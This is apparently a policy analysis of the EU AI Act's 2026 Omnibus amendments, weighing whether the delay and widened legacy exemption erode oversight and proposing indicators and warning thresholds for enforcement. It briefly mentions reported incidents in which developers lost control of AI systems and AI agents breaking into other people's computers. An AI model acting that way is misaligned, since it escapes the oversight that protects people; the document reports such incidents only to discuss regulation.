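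The delay was also easy to see, because the dates were public, journalists reported them and campaigners protested months before the vote. The wider exemption was much harder to notice, because a reader had to see that a change to Article 113 also affected the cut-off in Article 111, and then work out that software launched in 2027 could stay exempt for years. The argument about hidden erosion is therefore stronger for the exemption than for the delay.

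EDRi also complains that the Commission made little use of the Advisory Forum, the body through which companies, civil society and academics are supposed to advise on the Act. Uuk reports that the forum did not hold its second meeting until November 2026, a year after the Commission's proposal. The Commission may therefore have drafted its changes to the Act before one of the Act's own sources of advice was working.

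### Sixteen months of fast progress

A 16-month delay affects more people if companies adopt high-risk systems quickly. Suppose such systems assess a million job applicants a month when the delay begins. If that number stays the same, they will assess 16 million applicants before the duties start. If it rises steadily to two million a month by the end of the delay, they will assess 24 million.

The systems may also become harder to supervise. A recruiter can check a ranking of 50 applicants and question an odd result. If an AI agent writes the job advertisement, searches for candidates and interviews them before she sees any names, she is much less likely to notice a mistake. Such an agent could enter the market during the delay and keep the exemption afterwards.

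But the best evidence of fast change concerns advanced models, whose rules the EU did not postpone. The November open letter describes a "seismic shift" in systemic risk this year, citing dangerous cyberattack abilities and incidents in which developers lost control of their systems. It does not show how quickly employers, schools or welfare offices are changing their software. Progress in models makes rapid change there more likely, but companies can take years to replace a system that works.

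Fast progress also weakens the exemption, because companies that replace an old model with a better one will probably lose it. The exemption would then mostly protect systems that their makers neglect. This is somewhat reassuring, but an old, neglected hiring tool could be the kind of system that most needs checking.

Supporters of the delay could also point to fast progress, because a standard on human oversight that experts finish in 2027 may suit AI agents better than one rushed out in 2026. But there will always be a newer system, so fast progress is a reason to revise standards often and a poor reason to wait for them.

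### The six questions applied

The table applies the six questions from the ferry example to the postponement. The baselines are the enacted timetable, the law as it stood before 2024, and a start in August 2026 before the standards and authorities are ready.

| Question | Answer | Does the baseline matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the duty lost, or only later? | Later for most new systems; lost for exempt ones until their design changes significantly | Yes: nothing is lost compared with the law before 2024 |
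| Can the loss be recovered? | The duties return automatically; missing logs and past decisions mostly do not | Yes: if nobody had enforced the duties, many firms would not have kept logs anyway |
| Was the reason real and within the institutions' control? | Real, but partly of their own making, and too weak for some duties | No |
| What did people get in exchange? | Bans and stronger powers for the AI Office, but little for people whom high-risk systems assess | Partly: legislators might have passed the bans anyway |
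| Was the procedure open? | Public texts and recorded votes, but no full impact assessment | No |
| How much did AI change meanwhile? | A lot for advanced models; unclear for everyday high-risk systems | Partly: faster adoption matters more if authorities would have enforced the duties |

The choice of baseline does not change the answers about the reason and the procedure. The lateness was real, the institutions share the blame for it, and Parliament voted openly on a proposal that the Commission had not fully assessed. People who disagree about whether the delay was erosion could still agree on this.

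How much applicants lose from the delay depends heavily on what it is compared with. Measured against the enacted timetable, they lose 16 months of protection. If the duties had applied from August 2026 but nobody had enforced them, applicants would lose only what conscientious firms would have done voluntarily, plus a legal basis for complaints. The loss would be much larger if authorities had enforced the duties strictly, because companies would have had to fix their systems or stop selling them.

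The choice of comparison matters less for the exemption. Suppose the duties had started in August 2026 and a country's authority had opened only in 2028. The authority could still have ordered a firm that launched hiring software in June 2027 to add logs and an override function. Under the Omnibus it cannot, unless the firm significantly changes the software's design. The exemption is therefore a loss of oversight even compared with starting the duties before authorities were ready, as long as the authority would eventually have opened. It is no loss only when compared with the law before 2024.

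If erosion means a lasting loss of oversight, the delay alone does not count as erosion, provided the new dates hold. The wider exemption does count for systems that stay in use unchanged, though it could affect very few people.

### What would change their minds

The case for seeing the delay as repair would be weaker if the EU did not use the extra time. If the oversight standard were still unfinished in December 2027 and legislators postponed the duties again, it would be hard to argue that the first delay had prepared anyone. The case would also be weaker if many firms launched basic hiring tools in November 2027 and left them unchanged. Proof that ordinary companies had found logging and notices easy in 2026 would weaken it too, because legislators could then have kept those duties on schedule.

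The best evidence against the erosion view would be that the duties began on the planned date, authorities enforced them and few systems used the exemption. The lasting loss would then be small. A broad interpretation of "significant change" by the Commission would also reduce the loss. Reliable evidence that most firms and authorities could not have applied even the simple duties in August 2026 would weaken the claim that people lost much during the delay.

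The view that oversight held for advanced AI but slipped for everyday systems depends most on what the AI Office does next. The claim about advanced AI would fail if the Court of Justice ruled that the Act does not cover testing before release, or if the office repeatedly accepted developers' answers without checking them. The claim about everyday systems would be weaker if employers and lenders had voluntarily adopted the high-risk safeguards during the delay. A rejected applicant who asked for an explanation in 2027 and got one would be initial evidence of this, but promises from a few companies would not.

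## Measuring the Act's strength over time

What happens after December 2026 will mostly determine whether the delay repairs the Act or does lasting damage to it. Each side will be tempted to remember the events that suit it. One remedy is to record the same figures every year, starting before anyone knows how they will turn out. The record would need more than one figure because the AI Office's staffing and the law itself can change independently. For example, the Office could double its staff while legislators exempted most of the systems it supervises.

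### Ten indicators

The ten indicators in the table cover the law itself, preparations for applying it, regulators' capacity, and how much regulators use their powers.

| Group | Indicator | Formula | Source | How often | Weaker if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Delay | Months between the start date enacted in 2024 and the current one, for each duty | Official Journal | After each amendment | It rises |
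| Law | Duties cut | Number of 2024 duties removed or narrowed | Amended Act and the Commission's delegated acts | After each change | It rises |
| Law | Exempt systems | Exempt products ÷ all high-risk products in a fixed sample | Survey of products on sale | Yearly | It rises |
| Readiness | Standards | Harmonised standards in force ÷ standards requested | Official Journal | Quarterly | It stalls or falls |
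| Readiness | Authorities | Member states with permanent authorities that have legal powers ÷ 27 | Commission's list and national laws | Twice a year | It stalls or falls |
| Capacity | Staff | People working in the AI Office's safety and compliance units | Answers to MEPs, budget documents | Yearly | It falls |
| Capacity | Staff per provider | Those staff ÷ providers the office supervises | The same, plus a count of providers | Yearly | It falls |
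| Capacity | Budget | Spending on enforcement, adjusted for inflation | EU budget | Yearly | It falls |
| Use | Formal steps | Separate counts of information requests, evaluations, proceedings, orders and fines | Commission announcements and decisions | Twice a year | They fall while incidents or complaints rise |
| Use | Response time | Median days from an incident's disclosure to the first formal step | Company and Commission statements | After each incident | It rises |

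Small choices of definition can change most of these figures, including the count of authorities. By the deadline in August 2025, 13 of the 27 member states had named at least one authority, according to Rost. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries, according to Marcelin. In December, 24 countries had a regulator of some kind, but 11 of the regulators were temporary. A chart of 13, 8 and 24 would show a collapse and then a strong recovery, even though each number measures something different. The indicator in the table includes only permanent authorities with legal powers, so it could not have been higher than 13 in December.

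Even a single country can be hard to classify. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had not named a national supervisor. Denmark was not among the three countries that had no regulator in December, so either it named one in the autumn or the two reports used different definitions. The count should therefore include the legal act behind each entry.

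The share of finished standards depends on how the drafting committee divides its work. In December 2026, one of the nine main standards was in force, or 11 percent. If the committee had not split the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight into three, the same amount of finished work would have counted as one of seven, or 14 percent.

Staff numbers also depend on which units are counted. The 36-person team in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) was one unit of an office that had 145 people. Counting the safety and compliance units together is safer, and they had 72 people in July. The office sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies in August, so it had fewer than 2.4 of these staff per model provider. The Omnibus also made the office responsible for many AI systems. If that doubled the number of providers to 60, the ratio would drop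 to 1.2 even if no staff left.

The AI Office's response time depends on what counts as its first formal step. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests 25 days later, but it didn't send specific questions about the incidents until 6 November, 99 days after the disclosure. Both figures are defensible, so the rule has to be set before the next incident. It is better to count only a step that concerns the incident itself, because the AI Office might have sent a general questionnaire anyway.

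Siemens researchers split Articles 8 to 15 into 87 separate requirements, and someone could go through that list after each amendment to count the duties cut. New duties and bans need a separate count, because in a net count a ban on undressing apps would cancel out the loss of a training duty.

Exempt systems are the hardest to count because they do not have to appear in the EU's database. A researcher could instead pick 100 hiring, credit-scoring and education products on sale in December 2027 and note when each first reached the market. Checking the same products every year would show how many lose their exemption through a redesign, how many leave the market, and how many stay on sale unchanged.

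### Data that the Act itself produces

The Act requires governments and the Commission to report much of what such a record needs. The table draws on Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the whole amended Act. The last column covers only what each article requires, and an institution may publish more.

| Article | Who reports what | When | Publication required? |
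|---|---|---|---|
| 70(6) | Member states: their authorities' money and staff, and whether these are adequate | Every two years, next by 2 August 2027 | No |
| 71 | Providers and public deployers: entries in the EU database | Continuously | Mostly |
| 73(11) | National authorities: serious incidents with high-risk systems | Immediately | No |
| 74(2) | National authorities: use of prohibited practices, and measures taken | Yearly | No |
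| 75d(4) | AI Office: its decisions on the AI systems it supervises | After each decision | Yes |
| 99(11) | Member states: fines and related court cases | Yearly | No |
| 112(2) | Commission: possible changes to the Act, including to its supervision | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | No |
| 112(5) | Commission: the AI Office's powers and resources | By 2 August 2028 | No |
| 112(3) | Commission: review of the whole Act | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | Yes |

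The reports on national resources could be the most useful of these, because they cover all 27 countries and are due four months before the Annex III duties begin. But member states send them to the Commission, which passes them to the AI Board for discussion. Journalists and researchers would have to request them under EU access-to-documents rules, and the Commission could refuse or take months to answer. The first reports were due in August 2025, when about half the member states had no authority whose resources they could report.

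Official data are scarcest on the developers of the most capable models. When the AI Office closes a case about an AI system, it has to publish the decision even if it found no breach, so outsiders will be able to compare the number of breaches found with the number of cases closed. But Article 101, on fines for model developers, only requires the Commission to inform the AI Board "as appropriate". The Commission will probably announce a large fine anyway. It is less likely to publish a list of its information requests. The public learned about several of those in 2026 from unnamed sources and remarks to journalists.

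The first big review will also come too early to judge the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the report due by 2 August 2028 must cover national authorities' resources, the fines they have imposed and the standards adopted. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties but did not change this date. Under the original timetable, the Commission would have had two years of experience with Annex III systems and one year with AI in products. Now it will have eight months with Annex III systems and none with AI in products, because the duties for those products start on the day the report is due.

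The same article requires the Commission to count how many companies enter the market and how many of them are small. It does not mention the systems that escape the high-risk duties through the legacy exemption. An official review could therefore give a precise figure for new companies without counting these exempt systems, which are the most lasting effect of the delay.

The Omnibus added one rule on capacity that is almost impossible to measure. Under the final text, the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure. Under a recital, it should also have enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but neither the rule nor the recital gives a number. The office may also recover its full costs from companies it finds in breach, while fines go into the general EU budget. The budget indicator should therefore include recovered costs and leave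 out fines.

Two newer sources of data could help measure the Act's strength in everyday uses of AI. From December 2027, the deployers that must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights will have to send the results to their national authority. Uuk reports that the Commission plans to turn its template for these assessments into an automated online tool, which would make them easy to count. If the Commission also published how many reports its complaint and whistleblower tools receive, people could compare the regulator's activity with the problems reported to it.

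### What existing trackers leave out

Several organisations already follow the Act, but mostly to help people find rules and news. OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, explains what the office does and how high its fines can go. It gives no figures for staff, budget or cases. It lists 2004 as the year the office started, although its text correctly gives 2024. A researcher who downloaded the whole database could easily miss this minor error.

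artificialintelligenceact.eu has a checklist for groups that want to monitor the Commission, with 34 categories of EU enforcement activity and 18 evaluation tasks between 2025 and 2031. It is a good guide to what should happen. Its introduction follows the original timetable, so a user has to correct the dates for high-risk systems, and somebody still has to record whether the Commission carried out each task and how late it was.

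The Commission's Omnibus proposal, available on the Council of the EU's website, describes an online platform run by the Commission that covers guidelines, national authorities and harmonised standards. The platform is meant for companies, which need to know the current position, but anyone studying the Act's history also needs the earlier ones. If the Commission updates a list of authorities by overwriting it, nobody can later see that a country named its authority two years late, unless someone saved a dated copy.

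*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) had to rely on official websites, press articles and legal blogs for information about national authorities. One week before the August 2025 deadline, it found most member states behind schedule. Many had announced nothing, or had announced a choice without putting it into law. A yes-or-no list does not distinguish between these two groups. Repeating the study every year would be more valuable than another one-off survey.

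Uuk's newsletter comes closest to a continuous record. Its November 2026 issue describes meetings at which the AI Office gave an update on enforcement and governments compared their experience of market surveillance, but it gives no numbers from either. A newsletter also tends to report what happened rather than what didn't, so a reader could follow every issue without noticing that a country had gone two years without an inspection.

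### A worked example for December 2026

One illustrative measure is the average delay of five start dates relative to the 2024 timetable. The delay is 16 months for Annex III systems, 12 each for AI in Annex I products and regulatory sandboxes, 4 for the marking of content by older generators, and 0 for enforcement against model developers. The unweighted average is 8.8 months.

An unweighted average treats a late sandbox as no less serious than a late duty to let a recruiter overrule a ranking. A weighted average instead multiplies each delay by a weight and adds up the results, with the weights summing to 100 percent.

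| Emphasis | Annex III | Annex I | Sandboxes | Marking | Model enforcement | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8.8 months |
| Advanced models | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 4.4 months |
| Everyday uses | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 12.4 months |

All three averages describe the same law on the same day. A Commission official who wanted to show that the Act was strong could quote 4.4 months, and a campaigner could quote 12.4. Both figures would be arithmetically correct. The official and the campaigner disagree about whether rogue AI agents or biased hiring tools matter more, which an average cannot settle.

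The choice of rows can also change the average, just as weights do, even when no weights are stated. Annex III covers eight areas, such as employment, education and policing. If each area gets its own row, the unweighted average rises to 13 months. Adding three rules that started on time (the first bans, the duties of model developers and the duty to disclose chatbots) to the original five rows lowers the average to 5.5 months. Anyone who publishes an average should therefore print the individual delays next to it.

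Even with agreed weights, the index leaves out the legacy exemption, because a hiring tool that may never have to comply has no number of months to enter. The average would be 8.8 however many products the exemption covered. The average also doesn't change when duties start, so if nobody amends the law again, it will still be 8.8 in 2035, long after all the duties have started.

Tracking the average number of months left until each deadline solves the second problem. On 2 December 2026, 12 months remained for Annex III systems, 20 for Annex I products, 8 for sandboxes and none for the other two, an average of 8. If the dates hold, the average will be 3.2 on 2 August 2027, 1.6 on 2 December 2027 and zero on 2 August 2028. If legislators postponed the Annex III duties by another year in July 2027, the August figure would be 5.6 instead of 3.2, making the delay hard to overlook.

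### Few fines can mean compliance or inaction

Fines attract the most attention and are among the hardest figures to interpret. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, has a much longer record than the AI Act. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* of January 2025 put total fines since then at €5.88 billion. Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, accounted for €3.5 billion. Luxembourg came second with about €746 million, nearly all from a single fine against Amazon.

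The same survey found that fines across Europe had fallen by a third in a year, to €1.2 billion. The previous year's total included a single €1.2 billion fine against Meta, and without it the total would have roughly doubled, so the fall is not evidence that regulators became more lenient. When one case can reverse the trend, the number and type of cases are a better measure of enforcement than the total value of fines.

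A low rate of fines is also ambiguous. The privacy group noyb calculated in January 2025 that about 1.3 percent of cases before national data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. noyb, which brings many complaints itself, regards the figure as a sign of weak enforcement. It could be right, but some complaints are unfounded, and some companies fix the problem as soon as an authority writes to them. The percentage doesn't distinguish these cases from those that an authority dropped.

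Suppose three countries each report no fines for hiring software in 2028. The first inspected 200 products and found minor faults in five, which the makers corrected. The second inspected 200, found serious faults in 80 and only sent the makers a letter. The third inspected none. Job applicants are well protected in the first country and badly protected in the second, while in the third their protection depends on whether makers happen to comply. Distinguishing these cases requires the number of inspections, the share that found a breach and the share of breaches that were corrected.

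The AI Office could produce such figures for its copyright questions. A year after it sent them, anyone can check how many of the missing training-data summaries have been published. The absence of fines would be a success if nearly all of them have, but would look like weakness if few have.

The AI Office has five years to punish a breach by the provider of an AI system it supervises. If the breach is a continuing one, the five years start on the day it ends. An early year without fines may therefore only mean that investigations are still running.

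### Counting people without counting skills

In a staff figure, a newly hired assistant counts the same as an experienced model evaluator. The AI Office could reach 110 people in its two main units by hiring 38 lawyers and still have no one who can judge whether a developer's safety test was sound.

The Act offers a way to check this for national authorities. Article 70(3) lists seven fields that their permanent staff must cover between them: AI, data and computing, privacy, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. A researcher could ask each authority how many of these fields it covers with at least one full-time specialist. An authority with 12 staff might cover more fields than one with 40. Because the authorities would be reporting on themselves, it would be sensible to ask for the specialists' job titles and qualifications as well.

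### Experts whose standards may drift

Experts can rate things that are missing from simple counts, such as whether an authority asks difficult questions or accepts whatever a company sends. But experts may become stricter or more lenient over time without noticing. Political scientists who study democratic backsliding have argued about this problem.

Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, pointed out that most evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy rested on expert judgement. They looked instead at indicators that rely less on judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. To explain the gap, they considered whether leaders had turned to subtler methods that such indicators do not capture, or whether experts had begun to give lower scores for the same conduct. Their simulations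 showed that a shift in the experts' standards could account for some or all of the apparent decline, though they did not claim to have proved that it did.

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They are involved in V-Dem, a project that has experts rate countries on hundreds of indicators. They argued that the supposedly objective indicators cover only part of what democracy means and also involve judgement, and they found little evidence that V-Dem's experts had become systematically more pessimistic. Their point about coverage holds even though they were defending their own data.

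Both sides' arguments apply to the AI Act. The wider legacy exemption supports Knutsen and colleagues, because an expert who reads Article 111 would notice a change that a count of postponed dates leaves out. Little and Meng's worry is just as relevant, because after a year of headlines about AI agents breaking into other people's computers, an expert might rate the AI Office more harshly in 2027 than in 2025, even if it had become better at its job.

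A more basic problem with Rost's ratings of the AI Act is that he made them all himself. He acknowledges that another analyst could reach different conclusions, especially on the border between "adequate" and "strained", both of which appear among his ratings of the Act. If a different analyst repeated the exercise in 2028 and moved one rating by a single step, nobody could tell whether the Act had changed or the two analysts had judged it differently.

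More raters would help, and V-Dem uses a statistical model to measure how much its experts disagree. But measuring disagreement would not detect a shift that all the experts share, because if they all become gloomier by the same amount, they will agree as closely as before.

One safeguard is to give the experts the same invented cases every year. For example, they might read about an authority with 20 staff that took four months to answer a complaint and then ordered a small correction. If the average score for this authority drops from 6 out of 10 in 2026 to 4 in 2028, the drop reflects a change in the experts, because the case is the same. Another safeguard is to ask newly recruited experts to rate 2026 again without seeing the earlier scores. If ratings and counts still point in different directions, the disagreement is worth investigating, because it may be due to a change that nobody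 has found a way to count.

### Warning thresholds fixed in advance

People can explain away almost any single setback after it happens, but this is harder if they agreed beforehand what would count as one. Rost follows this principle by listing the findings that would disprove his conclusions. The thresholds in the table are proposals, most of them based on deadlines or targets that the EU's institutions have set for themselves.

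| Group | Warning if | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislators postpone the Annex III duties a second time | Before 2 December 2027 |
| Law | Legislators move medical devices out of the Act without equivalent rules on human oversight | Before 2 August 2028 |
| Readiness | The Commission has not published its guidelines for AI in products | 1 August 2027 |
| Readiness | Any member state lacks a permanent authority with legal powers | 2 August 2027 |
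| Readiness | The human oversight standard is not in force as a harmonised standard | 2 September 2027 |
| Capacity | The AI Office's two main units have fewer than 110 staff | 31 December 2027 |
| Use | The AI Office has not formally evaluated any model | 2 August 2027 |

A second postponement would be the most serious of these warnings because the cut-off for the legacy exemption now depends on the date the high-risk duties begin. If legislators move that date again, the exemption will grow even if they don't mention it. With another 12-month delay, most hiring tools released in that year could stay outside the high-risk rules until somebody redesigned them.

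The staffing threshold of 110 people is the 72 on staff in July 2026 plus the 38 that the Commission requested, and it allows a full year for hiring. It is much lower than the 200 that Axel Voss wanted, and an office that misses it will have fewer staff than the Commission itself asked for. The date for the oversight standard gives companies only three months to use it before the duty begins, but if the standard progresses as quickly as the one on quality management, it will be ready earlier.

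The threshold for evaluations is more a matter of judgement. The AI Office might have good reasons not to evaluate a model in its first year, for example if developers answered all its questions fully. But it cannot know how far to trust those answers if it has never tested a model. One evaluation in 12 months is also not much to ask of an evaluation unit that, according to Stan, had 36 staff in July 2026.

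Fixed thresholds can be gamed, so they need to be read alongside the other indicators. A government could name a permanent authority on 1 August 2027 and give it two employees, or the AI Office could run a quick and undemanding test to avoid scoring zero. The reports on national resources are also due by 2 August 2027, so a government that created a barely staffed authority would have to disclose its staffing at almost the same time.

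A missed threshold calls for an explanation but does not prove erosion, which requires a lasting loss. If guidelines appear six weeks late and companies still have time to use them, little harm is done. It would be sensible to check each missed threshold again after 12 months. If a missing national authority has opened by then, the miss was a delay. If a country still has no authority in August 2028, three years after the legal deadline, its residents have lost some public oversight of AI, even if the Act still requires an authority.

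The rule must also apply in the other direction. If the duties are in force, the standard is finished and all 27 authorities are open in December 2027, people who called the delay erosion should accept that most of it was not. The Act's Advisory Forum would be a good place to agree on such terms. According to Uuk, in November 2026 it elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views, and was still deciding what to work on. Both sides would find it hard to reject a list of thresholds that the two co-chairs had signed before the results were known.
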